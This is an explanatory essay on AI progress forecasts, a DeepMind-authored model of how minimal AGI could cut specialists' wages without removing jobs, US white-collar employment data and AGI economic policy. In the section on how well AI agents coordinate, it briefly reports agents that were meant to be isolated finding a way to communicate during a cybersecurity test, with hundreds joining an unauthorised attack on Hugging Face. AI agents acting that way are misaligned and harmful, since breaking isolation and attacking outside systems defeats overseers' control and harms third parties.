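| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
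| Share of work tasks people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests in the table were higher than most people's but still far too low. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He thinks he went wrong partly because he expected the pace of AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, to fall halfway back to the older trend. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

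Eighteen months is a short period, and the six results in the table are not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, it will probably beat expectations in mathematics, programming and revenue at once. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have done well in this period, whether or not they understood its causes. Todd also chose which forecasts to include and graded his own.

Some forecasters did much better than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey answers with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the score was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the forecast. These forecasters also underestimated progress on some tests, but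 they can't have been badly wrong about the overall pace.

A longer record supports Todd's main finding, however. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters answered questions about risks to humanity, and 38 of those questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters did so most. Language models scored far higher than forecasters had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts in the 2026 survey also underestimated progress. They forecast that AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

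Beating a benchmark early doesn't necessarily bring AGI closer by the same amount. A late-2024 snapshot of the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives a median of 11 December 2026. AI then beat most people's expectations on one test after another, yet that median moved about nine months later. The median for general AI has swung back and forth, from mid-2030 when GPT-4o and o3 were OpenAI's leading models, to April 2033 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, to November 2030 later that year. Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automating a company's programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and seven months later he expected AI to take over the research as well in 2027.

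### What company leaders got wrong

Company leaders look worse on a list of their boldest claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions. By September it had settled five, and four of those had missed. Three of the misses were predictions by company leaders for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce. (The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's claim in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years.)

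Five predictions are too few to establish a success rate, especially since the website picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. Altman's seems to have come true late, since by May 2026 Hassabis was saying that coding agents made engineers much more productive, but Musk's was wrong. In January 2025, Amodei made a broader prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. Its deadline is about the same as Legg's.

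Todd's results are consistent with the list of misses because company leaders have been roughly right about what AI would do but have expected it too soon. Todd suggests that when they predicted something in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

A founder of an AI laboratory knows things that outsiders don't, and this advantage should be greatest in a short-range forecast such as Legg's, which covers 13 months, because developers may already be testing the ideas behind the models they will release in 2027. If DeepMind had an AI that learned well on the job, Legg would probably know about it and Metaculus forecasters wouldn't.

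But insiders see AI mostly where it works best. Lambert suggests that top researchers expect AI to surpass them soon because they are watching it transform their own engineering, and the Slack polls show how easily people can overestimate such an effect. Researchers also see only their own company's models. Tadepalli notes that DeepMind's published results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to the rapid acceleration METR described at Anthropic. What Legg sees inside DeepMind may therefore be less dramatic than the account of Anthropic that changed so many minds in November.

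Commercial interest is a reason for caution, but it can't fully explain short timelines. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down, and its forecasts are bolder than Legg's. Other motives can also distort forecasts. Hassabis told Axios that he had used "a little bit provocative" terms partly to make governments and economists prepare. He was apparently referring to phrases such as "foothills of the singularity", not to his dates, but a person who wants others to hurry also has a reason to prefer early dates.

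Agreement between insiders and outsiders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of November's forecasts drew on the same METR report. Lifland and colleagues relied on it more than on any other source, and Patel cited it near the start of his essay. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high, these forecasts will be too early. Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but thought people should have made many of these changes months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their research was moving. He worried that some people were now going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%.

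Legg's position seems to be a reason to take him more seriously about what AI will be able to do, but slightly less seriously about the date. Todd's rule for company leaders allows up to three times as long as they say. Applied to Legg's 13 months, it would put minimal AGI between the end of 2027 and early 2030. The rule fits him only loosely, because it comes from much shorter predictions and he gave a probability rather than a promise.

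## How minimal AGI could lower wages without removing jobs

Minimal AGI wouldn't necessarily put anyone out of work. *Organizing Intelligence*, by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Legg, gives an example in which everybody keeps their job when it arrives, but specialists' pay falls by 30%. Imas directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, where Koh is a research scientist. The three presented the same ideas in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, two days before the date on the paper.

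The three authors stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. But in a note on 5 November, Imas predicted that AI's impact "will likely show up in wages before market structure or employment".

AI beats people on many tests but has changed the economy little. One proposed explanation is that most tests compare one AI with one person, while companies compete with each other. A company can combine people who are good at different things, so a team may outperform an AI that beats most of its members individually.

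### Competence and coordination

The model rates every worker, whether a person or a copy of an AI, on competence at tasks (coding and writing in the example) and on coordination with others.

A team's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its average coding score, a, and its average writing score, b:

L = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

A coder who scores 9 and 1 on the two tasks has a competence of 1.8 alone. But a coder and a writer together average 5 on each task, so their combined competence is 5.

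In a firm with m workers and an average coordination score of c:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c ÷ (1 + m)

- The term e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) is the gain from dividing up the work. It grows quickly in a small firm and then levels off.
- The term (1 + m)^c is what workers gain by building on what their colleagues have done.
- Dividing by (1 + m) accounts for the attention that workers lose as they have more colleagues to deal with.

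If c is below 1, the lost attention eventually outweighs the gains, and output per worker starts to fall. It peaks where the benefit of dividing the work a little further, 1.75/(1 + m)², equals the extra cost of coordination, (1 − c)/(1 + m). Solving for m gives the best firm size:

m = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this formula because it raises output by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Better coders therefore make a firm more productive, but enlarging it becomes worthwhile only if coordination improves.

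The best firm size is 6 workers when c is 0.75, 34 when c is 0.95 and 174 when c is 0.99. When c is 1 or more, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm doesn't employ everybody. In this model, the reason is that people's coordination is below 1.

### Fourteen people without AI

The example has 14 workers. The six coders and six writers each have a coordination score of 0.75, and the two coordinators, who are weak at both coding and writing, each have 0.97. Firms can sell everything these workers produce for 0.30 a unit, and anyone who doesn't work for a firm gets 0.25 from an alternative such as a job elsewhere.

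| Who works together | Output per person | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| One coder alone | 3.6 | 1.09 |
| Six coders | 5.0 | 1.49 |
| Three coders and three writers | 13.8 | 4.13 |
| Three coders, three writers and a coordinator | 13.0 | 4.15 for specialists, 2.41 for the coordinator |

Coders' pay nearly triples when the writers join them, even though nobody gets better at coding. Imas and colleagues call this combination of different strengths "mosaic intelligence".

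The twelve specialists do best in two firms of six, which produce 165.3 units in total. A single firm of twelve would produce 158.9, because its members would spend too much effort on coordination.

A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70, less than anyone else. Adding one to each firm raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0, or about 8 units per coordinator, because the specialists then work together better. Firms compete for workers until each person's pay equals the value of what that person adds, so the coordinators earn 2.41.

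### What happens when minimal AGI arrives

The minimal AGI in the example matches the human average of 1.69 for competence and 0.78 for coordination. Firms can run any number of copies at a cost of 1 each.

An AI firm works best with about seven copies. It spends 7 on computing and each copy produces about 4.95 units, so a unit costs about 0.20 to make. At the old price of 0.30, the firm would take in about 10.4. Anyone can start such a firm, so new ones enter until the price falls to about 0.20 and the profit is gone. AI firms also start serving a second, much smaller market that the fourteen people had not served because they earned more in the large one.

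The people keep their jobs because a team of seven people still produces 13.0 units per person, more than two and a half times what an AI copy produces. But their output now sells for a third less, so specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' pay falls from 2.41 to 1.30, a cut of 46%.

The fall in price explains most of these cuts. If the two teams of seven had stayed together and sold their output at the new price, specialists would earn about 2.79 and coordinators about 1.62. Instead, about seven of the specialists move to AI firms, and the other five work with both coordinators. Specialists gain slightly from the move because their strong skills are valuable to a team of mediocre copies. Coordinators lose because the two of them now share five specialists instead of twelve.

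### The lost scarcity premium

Before AI arrived, specialists earned more than 16 times the 0.25 they could get elsewhere. Most of that was a scarcity premium, because the economy had only twelve specialists, buyers wanted far more than those twelve could produce, and no firm could make another specialist.

An AI firm that wants more output can run more copies of the AI, which cost 1 each. One specialist adds as much output as 2.90 copies, so the firm won't pay a specialist more than 2.90. A person with the same abilities as the AI would earn 1, the cost of a copy. Specialists still earn a premium because, unlike the AI's, their strengths are uneven, but the price of computing now limits that premium.

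Lower pay may not reduce a worker's standard of living if prices also fall. The example measures pay in units of computing cost, and the price of what the workers produce has fallen too. A specialist's pay used to buy 13.8 units of that product and now buys about 14.4. A specialist who bought nothing else would be slightly better off, while one who spent everything on rent would be 30% poorer if rents hadn't changed. Coordinators are worse off in both cases, since their pay used to buy 8.0 units and now buys 6.4. Judging living standards from these wages therefore requires some idea of what else AI makes cheaper.

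### Three stronger kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then improve the AI's competence, its coordination, or both.

| AI | Score at each task | Coordination | Specialist pay | Coordinator pay | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
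| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

Supercompetent AI is better than every person at both tasks, but its coordination is no higher than 1. It makes the product so cheaply that the specialists move to the small market and earn less than a tenth of what they earned before AI. The coordinators, who are the worst at both tasks, join the AI firms, where they help copies of the AI work together and earn more than the specialists.

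Supercooperative AI has a coordination score above 1 but doesn't beat the best people at every task. A firm made up of copies of this AI has lower costs per unit as it grows, so a single giant AI firm takes over the large market. The small market has too few buyers for that, and all the specialists there keep their jobs. About half of the coordinators lose theirs because the AI can now work without their help. Imas and colleagues think regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent such a giant firm in practice.

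In this model, ASI is better than every person at both tasks and at coordination, and its coordination is above 1. *From AGI to ASI* sets a far higher bar, which is outperforming tens of thousands of experts. The specialists still have jobs in the small market, but they earn 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 they could get elsewhere. The model covers only an ASI near this threshold and leaves open what would happen to employment if it kept improving.

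### Gradual and sudden job loss

In these examples, people keep working partly because their alternative is so poor. Imas and colleagues therefore raise the value of that alternative from 0.25 to 1, the cost of an AI copy. Pay can't fall below that level, so as AI improves further, people lose their jobs instead of taking lower pay.

In the gradual case, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its score on each task rises from 3 to 3.4. At the start, a firm in the small market employs about 4.6 specialists alongside AI (the model allows fractions of a person), and the others have already lost their jobs. That number falls to 2.4 when the AI's score reaches 3.15 and to zero at about 3.30.

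In the sudden case, the AI scores 4 at each task throughout, while its coordination score rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs until that score reaches about 0.852, when AI firms become cheaper than human firms and all twelve lose their jobs at once. This is still well below the coordination score of 1 at which a giant firm would take over.

Which case applies depends on whether people and AI work well in the same firm. If a mixed team produces more than people and AI do separately, the firm replaces people gradually as AI improves. If separate firms work better, the human firms survive only while they are cheaper. An economy can switch from the gradual case to the sudden one as AI coordination improves.

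Wages would give warning of the sudden job loss, but employment figures would not. Specialists' pay falls from 1.14 to 1 before their jobs disappear, which supports Imas's advice to look for the effects of AI in wages first. Every human firm in the example is identical, so they all fail at the same moment. In a real economy, firms have different costs, so the job losses would probably be more spread out over time.

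### How well AI agents work together now

The model makes coordination the main limit on AI firms, so the authors needed evidence that current AI is bad at it. Imas and colleagues cite several studies of AI agents working in teams:

- Cemri and colleagues found that teams failed on 41–87% of tasks, because agents pursued conflicting aims, lost information when they handed over work or failed to check it properly.
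- Kim and colleagues found that adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks whose steps had to follow in order. Uncoordinated groups magnified early errors by up to 17.2 times.
- The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a team's output grows in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the number of agents would therefore raise output by only about 40–60%.

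The output of a large firm in the model also grows roughly in proportion to its size raised to the power c, so Ord's estimates can serve as the AI's coordination score. These estimates imply that the best AI team has only about two to four members. They are also below the 0.78 that minimal AGI needs in the example, but the comparison is loose because the authors made up the human scores. The authors acknowledge that Ord's figures probably understate the value of AI teams, which can finish a job sooner even when they waste effort.

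Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and reported that agents trained as a team tend to end up working independently. Sol Messing, who works on AI evaluation at Google DeepMind, said this is because current models can't keep learning on the job and get confused when given more and more background information, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026) ("No layoffs, but experts' pay falls 30% first"). If Messing is right, progress on continual learning could improve coordination too.

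One example that Imas and colleagues give also supports the opposite view. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents weren't doing their assigned work, but the attack also showed that the agents could coordinate.

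The authors think AI could eventually overcome the limits that people face. Copies of one model share the same internal representations, can hand over all their work without summarising it and have no careers to protect. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an earlier essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, goes further and predicts that companies run entirely by AI will grow and coordinate at unprecedented speed.

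*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines a catalogue of failures drawn from 1,642 recorded runs of AI teams. Almost all of the failures matched problems that any group with a common goal must solve. Making the members identical doesn't remove these problems, though it may make some of them easier to solve.

AI teams could also improve without better models. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Over time, the agents develop specialised roles. If similar rules work in ordinary companies, AI teams could get better at coordinating quite suddenly, and tests of individual models wouldn't show the improvement.

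### How uneven people's skills are

The specialists' remaining premium depends on people having different strengths. An experiment for the essay tested 100 people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. 新智元 reports that a person's score in one subject barely predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

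The first finding is surprising because psychologists have found for more than a century that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. The sample of a hundred people is also small. If people's strengths overlap more than this sample suggests, teams gain less from combining them, and people have less protection from an AI of average ability.

The 32% figure fits the model better. If the example's twelve specialists formed pairs at random, five of the eleven possible partners for each person would have the same speciality. The average competence of a pair would be about 3.5. A coder and a writer together would score 5, which is about 41% better. If the test scored pairs in a comparable way, the example's invented scores exaggerate the benefit of matching people, but not greatly.

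### What the wage cut depends on

Imas and colleagues admit that their formula for output is "a little 'ad hoc'". They prove some results for a much wider range of formulas, including that AI with coordination above the threshold concentrates production in large markets. They found the wages in the example by numerical search and checked that no new firm could profitably enter, but a different formula would give different wages.

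The size of the pay cut depends heavily on the harmonic mean, which suits work in which every project needs both skills and brilliant code can't make up for bad writing. If a plain average were more accurate, a lone coder's competence would be 5, the same as a mixed team's, and the human average would be about 4.4. Minimal AGI would have to match that higher average, and when it arrived, specialists' pay would fall from 4.15 to about 1.1, instead of to 2.90. Everyone would still have a job, but the pay cut would be more than twice as large.

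The weakest assumption is probably that there is only one type of AI. Every copy then has the same strengths and weaknesses, so only people can combine different strengths in a team. But companies already sell models with different strengths, as the ExpertCrowd-SWE results showed for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Suppose firms could rent one AI with a coder's task scores and another with a writer's, both with a coordination score of 0.78 and a cost of 1 per copy. Each would have a competence of 1.8, barely above the human average. Together they would have a competence of 5 and produce about 14.7 units per copy, more than the human teams do. Specialists' pay would fall to about 0.94, although neither AI alone would be much more competent than the minimal AGI in the example.

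Another assumption is that the price of computing stays the same however many copies firms run. With minimal AGI, pay in the example moves in proportion to this price. If the price halved, specialists would earn 1.45 and coordinators 0.65. If it rose by 43%, specialists would earn as much as they did before AI. Chips and electricity are limited, so sudden demand for AI workers could raise the price at first and make the wage cut smaller. The cut would then grow as companies built more data centres.

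Perfect competition has a similar effect. Firms in the model make no profit, so buyers get the whole benefit of cheaper production. If a few AI providers could charge 1.43 for a copy that cost them 1 to run, specialists would lose nothing and the providers would keep the difference. This market power would hurt buyers but protect some workers' pay. Employers with power over wages would have the opposite effect, because they could pay people less than their work is worth.

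The model also assumes that pay can fall immediately. Real employers seldom cut the pay of current staff and find it easier to stop hiring, so AI might affect jobs before wages, at least for people looking for their first job. Imas and colleagues themselves cite studies in which junior employment in exposed occupations fell by more than starting pay. Their prediction that AI will affect wages before jobs therefore seems less secure than the link between pay and computing costs.

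Finally, buyers in the model don't care whether a person or an AI made the product. 新智元 reports that the authors expect some spending to move to "relational" work, such as care, teaching and live events, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. Even an equally competent AI copy isn't a full substitute for a person in that work, so the price of computing would not limit pay in the same way.

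### Rival models

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a similar conclusion about pay without modelling firms. In *We Won't Be Missed*, he assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. In his model, as computing power expands, AI takes over all the work that the economy needs in order to grow, while people may keep some of the rest. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income approaches zero.

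Restrepo models the long-run economy, while the example in *Organizing Intelligence* assumes AI that is only as capable as the average person. In both models, people can keep working alongside AI that is better than they are, provided their pay is low enough compared with the cost of computing. In Restrepo's model, two workers who need the same amount of computing to replace are worth the same. For Imas and colleagues, a person's value also depends on the team, so a coordinator who is bad at every task can earn more than a specialist.

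An older approach, which Restrepo developed with the economist Daron Acemoglu, treats production as a list of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. Imas and colleagues prove that their model gives the same results if firm size doesn't affect productivity. In the version they illustrate, wages first rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the people who remain become more productive, then fall once too few tasks are left for them.

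The 14-person example lacks that initial rise because its AI arrives all at once, already as good as the average person at everything and cheap enough to undercut the old price. If AI improved one task at a time, or if computing were more expensive, specialists could gain at first. For instance, at a computing cost of 1.45 per copy, AI firms could still make the product for just under 0.30, and specialists would earn about 4.21, slightly more than they did without AI. Coordinators would still lose, earning about 1.88 instead of 2.41.

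## The DeepMind Institute debate on AGI and jobs

There is no readily available record of a DeepMind Institute debate on AGI and jobs after Legg's replies of 25 November 2026, so its date, speakers, arguments and any vote are unknown. But people connected with the institute had already written and spoken about the subject, and US employment figures provide a first test of what they and outside economists expect.

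### The institute

Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute on 16 September 2026. Legg leads it with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company that also aims to make academic work accessible to the public. Constantin reported that its topics range from safety to how everyone could get a stake in the growth AI produces.

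So far the DeepMind Institute has mainly published essays. It started with five, including an introduction by its three heads, and has since added at least six. One of the later ones, *The Economics of Intelligence*, presents a wage model by Imas and colleagues. The institute calls its essays "conversation starters" and says they reflect their authors' ideas, not Google's official view. The disclaimer is useful, but the economists who wrote the essays on wages and policy work for Google DeepMind, which would sell the AI whose effects they study.

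In a Financial Times interview for the launch, Legg said society needed a broader discussion now that people were starting to take powerful general AI seriously, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) ("DeepMind co-founder warns that AI capabilities must not run ahead of safety"). He still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 at that point, which means he raised his figure to 65% within about the next ten weeks.

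In the same interview, Legg doubted that GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. Announcing AGI under that definition is already a claim about jobs. Legg defines minimal AGI only by what an AI can do, so predicting its effect on employment requires a further argument about what employers and customers would do with it.

### Work done on a laptop

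The jobs most exposed to AI are those a person can do entirely from a laptop, which are also the jobs that count as cognitive work under Legg's laptop rule. A remote worker receives text, pictures and sound and sends back words, files and mouse clicks. An AI can do the same without a robot body, so it might lack only the ability to do the thinking the job requires.

The rule is a sensible guide to what AI could do, but the word "entirely" matters a great deal. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take the same time, and AI takes over nine of them. One person can now handle the tenth task for ten times as much work as before. What happens to employment depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls:

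people needed = growth in demand × share of the work that people still do

If customers buy three times as much, employers need 30% (3 × 0.1) of the workers they had. If customers buy ten times as much, nobody loses a job. But if AI also takes over the tenth task, employers need no workers, however much customers buy.

The economist Tyler Cowen described a real case of this kind in a talk at DeepMind. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was advertising for one person to do the work of a whole think tank with the help of AI agents. Cowen left open whether anyone could do that yet, but he expected the city's many think tanks, lobbies and charities to need rebuilding in some way. If the experiment works, Washington could have many more think tanks or far fewer people working in them. Fewer workers seems more likely, because keeping everyone employed would require demand for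 several times as many policy reports.

Minimal AGI would make the tenth task harder to find. By Legg's definition, such an AI has no cognitive weakness that a typical person lacks, so any work left for people in a laptop job would have to depend on something other than ability. An accountant might still have to sign the accounts because the law requires a person to take responsibility for them. A client might pay for an adviser they have known for twenty years. These are real reasons to employ someone, but they would justify fewer hours of work than the job involves today.

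Today's systems are some way from that point. Their weakness at continual learning matters more in an office than on a test, because much of an experienced employee's value comes from knowing how their company works. *What will be left for us to work on?*, an essay from a Princeton research group that evaluates AI agents, warns the public not to take higher benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's job. It accepts that this may happen but argues that factors besides capability also decide whether companies can use AI for real work. The laptop rule ignores those factors, so it is better for ranking jobs by exposure than for predicting when any of them will disappear.

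### Why people might keep working

In *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen rejects the view that AGI means mass unemployment. He says many jobs will still require people, and he appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from dividing up work even if one is better at all of it.

This could apply to AI. Suppose an AI can write 10 reports or answer 20 customer calls in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or answer 10 calls. The AI is faster at both. But in the time it takes to answer one call, the AI could write half a report, while a person could write only a tenth of one. If there aren't enough chips to run AI for everything, the economy produces most when people answer calls and AI writes reports.

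Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that people will have useful work as long as computing is scarce, but it gives little reason to expect that the work will pay enough to live on. In the same example, the person's 10 calls would take the AI half an hour, so an employer will pay the person at most half the price of an hour of AI. The person can earn up to $20 an hour if that price is $40, but only up to $1 if it falls to $2.

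Pay could hold up better in relational work, where customers want a person to do the job, but only if people with money buy enough of it to employ the workers who come from other jobs.

Cowen also expects people to have more leisure overall, though he asks over what period. AI has so far made him busier, and he says he is "working much harder". Both can be true, because people have a reason to work more when each hour is more productive and a reason to work less when their income is higher. The first effect may be stronger while AI still needs a lot of human direction, and the second may become stronger once AI needs less direction and people are richer.

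But a four-day week and a year of unsuccessful job applications both lower average hours worked, so Cowen's forecast of "more leisure" could come true in a way that many people would hate.

### Where outside economists disagree

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts participants in the wider argument into three camps. "The excited" include the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan and, marked with an asterisk, the economist David Autor. "The patient" include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. "The alarmed" include the economist Anton Korinek and the heads of several AI companies, among them Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

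According to the Carnegie Endowment, the camps disagree about when AI will complete many work tasks reliably and about how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. People who think reliable AI is a long way off have little reason to worry about mass unemployment soon, whatever they think about new jobs. For people who expect it within a few years, the level of worry depends almost entirely on how they expect job creation to go. Legg's forecast concerns only the timing of AI, so a person could accept his 65% estimate and belong to either the excited or the alarmed camp.

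Tractors replaced most farm workers, whose children and grandchildren found work in factories and offices, often in occupations that hadn't existed before. This history seems to support people who are excited about AGI, but those new jobs went to people because no machine could do them. An AI that can learn whatever a typical person can could also learn the new jobs, and employers might give it the work from the start. This is the main reason to think AGI could be different from earlier machines, though it applies much less to AI that still can't learn on the job.

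Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects progress towards AGI to raise productivity to unprecedented levels while labour plays a smaller part in the economy. The country as a whole would be richer, but people who live on wages might not be. He also questions the future value of education. A student who trains for eight years is counting on the skill to pay well for decades afterwards, and AI makes that less certain even if it never takes the student's job.

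*What will remain for people to do*, a paper on which types of paid work might survive much more capable AI, accepts that there are good reasons to discount claims that AGI is coming. But it argues that no single technical problem has ever attracted so much money and talent, and cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that investment has reached ten times the budget of the Manhattan Project. Spending on that scale is a reason for economists to work out the consequences of AGI before they know whether it will arrive, though it doesn't show that it will, let alone by 2028.

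### What has happened to employment

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios covered the report in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and lists AI as a possible cause.

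Office work has shrunk while other work has grown, roughly as Legg's laptop rule would predict, and the difference is too large to dismiss as noise. The studies of junior employment that Imas and colleagues cite in *Organizing Intelligence* also fit this pattern. An employer who finds that AI can do some of what a new graduate used to do can advertise fewer posts without laying anyone off.

Other evidence suggests little has changed. Imas himself wrote in November that the broader economy looked "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential growth in what AI agents can do. Benjamin Todd reviewed forecasts and found that most people had been right to expect no large effect on employment by October 2026.

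These findings are compatible. About 160 million people have jobs in the United States, so 1.5 million missing jobs are about 1% of the total. Hiring at hospitals, restaurants and building sites could hide a change of that size in the overall figures. People in their early twenties looking for a first office job could still notice it strongly, because a hiring slowdown mostly affects those who don't yet have one.

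If AI did cause much of the gap, the figures are another reason to doubt Imas's prediction that AI's effects will appear in wages before employment, since hiring seems to have changed first. The prediction may still hold for later, more capable AI, or for freelancers, whose rates can change with every contract.

### Why AI's share is hard to measure

The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and an estimate of what employment would have been. Employment has fallen by only about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 or so depend on the trend used in the estimate, and small changes to that trend add up over several years.

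Suppose, for illustration, that there were 60 million white-collar jobs at the start of 2020 and that the trend was growth of 1% a year. On that trend, there would be about 4.2 million more by November 2026. If trend growth had actually slowed to 0.7% a year, perhaps because fewer people were reaching working age, there would be only about 2.9 million more. That difference of 0.3 percentage points would reduce the estimated shortfall by nearly 1.3 million jobs, none of which would be due to AI.

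The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the whole decline. In April 2023 GPT-4 was about a month old, and few companies had reorganised any work around it. US interest rates had risen from almost zero to about 5% in little more than a year, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Many technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then decided they had too many staff. These causes probably explain much of the early decline. AI is a more plausible cause of the decline in 2025 and 2026, when it could do far more office work, but a single total for the whole period doesn't separate the early decline from the later one.

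A better method compares groups that should have faced the same economy but differed in their exposure to AI. Suppose that in exposed occupations junior employment fell by 12% and senior employment by 2%, a difference of 10 percentage points. In occupations with little exposure, junior employment rose by 1% and senior employment by 3%, a difference of 2 points. Because juniors did worse than seniors in both kinds of occupation, a researcher would subtract those 2 points and attribute the remaining 8 to exposure.

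Even this can mislead, because software companies use AI heavily and are unusually sensitive to interest rates, and they may cut junior hiring first when money is tight. The 8 points would then include the effect of interest rates on the same people. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing occupations within one company, but companies that adopt AI early differ from the rest in other ways too.

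Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are not much help, because a company sounds more modern and less troubled if it blames AI rather than falling sales. Some employers may also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work next year. AI would then have caused the loss of a job without doing any of the work, and the job could return if AI falls short of expectations.

The total could also make AI's effect look too small. Companies are spending enormous sums on data centres, which employ electricians and builders, and this spending may have helped create some of the 4.4 million jobs added elsewhere. If so, AI has destroyed some jobs and created others, and the total shows only the difference.

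AI has probably reduced hiring for some junior office jobs, but it seems unlikely to account for all 1.5 million. The figures do little to settle the argument between the Carnegie Endowment's three camps. The alarmed can point to the missing office jobs, the excited to the growth elsewhere, and the patient to interest rates. They mainly disagree about what happens once AI can do most tasks reliably, and no economy has reached that stage yet.

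### Policies for an uncertain outcome

The institute's main essay on what governments could do is by Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, which they first published in July. They evaluate eleven policies under four headings:

- agency and democratic empowerment
- welfare and resilience
- durability across scenarios
- feasibility and implementation

A policy can do well on one test and badly on another. Retraining grants, for example, are fairly easy to introduce because many countries already have them, but they are not durable if AI can do the new job before the student has learned it. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies might hold up much better if wages collapse, but a government would first have to acquire the shares. Agency is a less common test for an economic policy. A family that owns an asset is better placed than one with the same income that depends on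 a payment the next government could stop.

A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 interventions in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that needs almost no labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy (government help for particular industries).

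Regret here is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for that situation would have. Suppose retraining scores 8 out of 10 if AI causes mild disruption and 1 if it causes severe disruption. A large payment to everyone scores 3 and 9, and a negative income tax scores 7 in both cases. Retraining could turn out 8 points worse than the best choice, the universal payment 5 points worse, and the negative income tax only 2 points worse. The negative income tax therefore has the lowest maximum regret, although it isn't the best policy in either case. This method is attractive when nobody can say how likely each scenario is, but the result depends heavily on which scenarios and scores are used.

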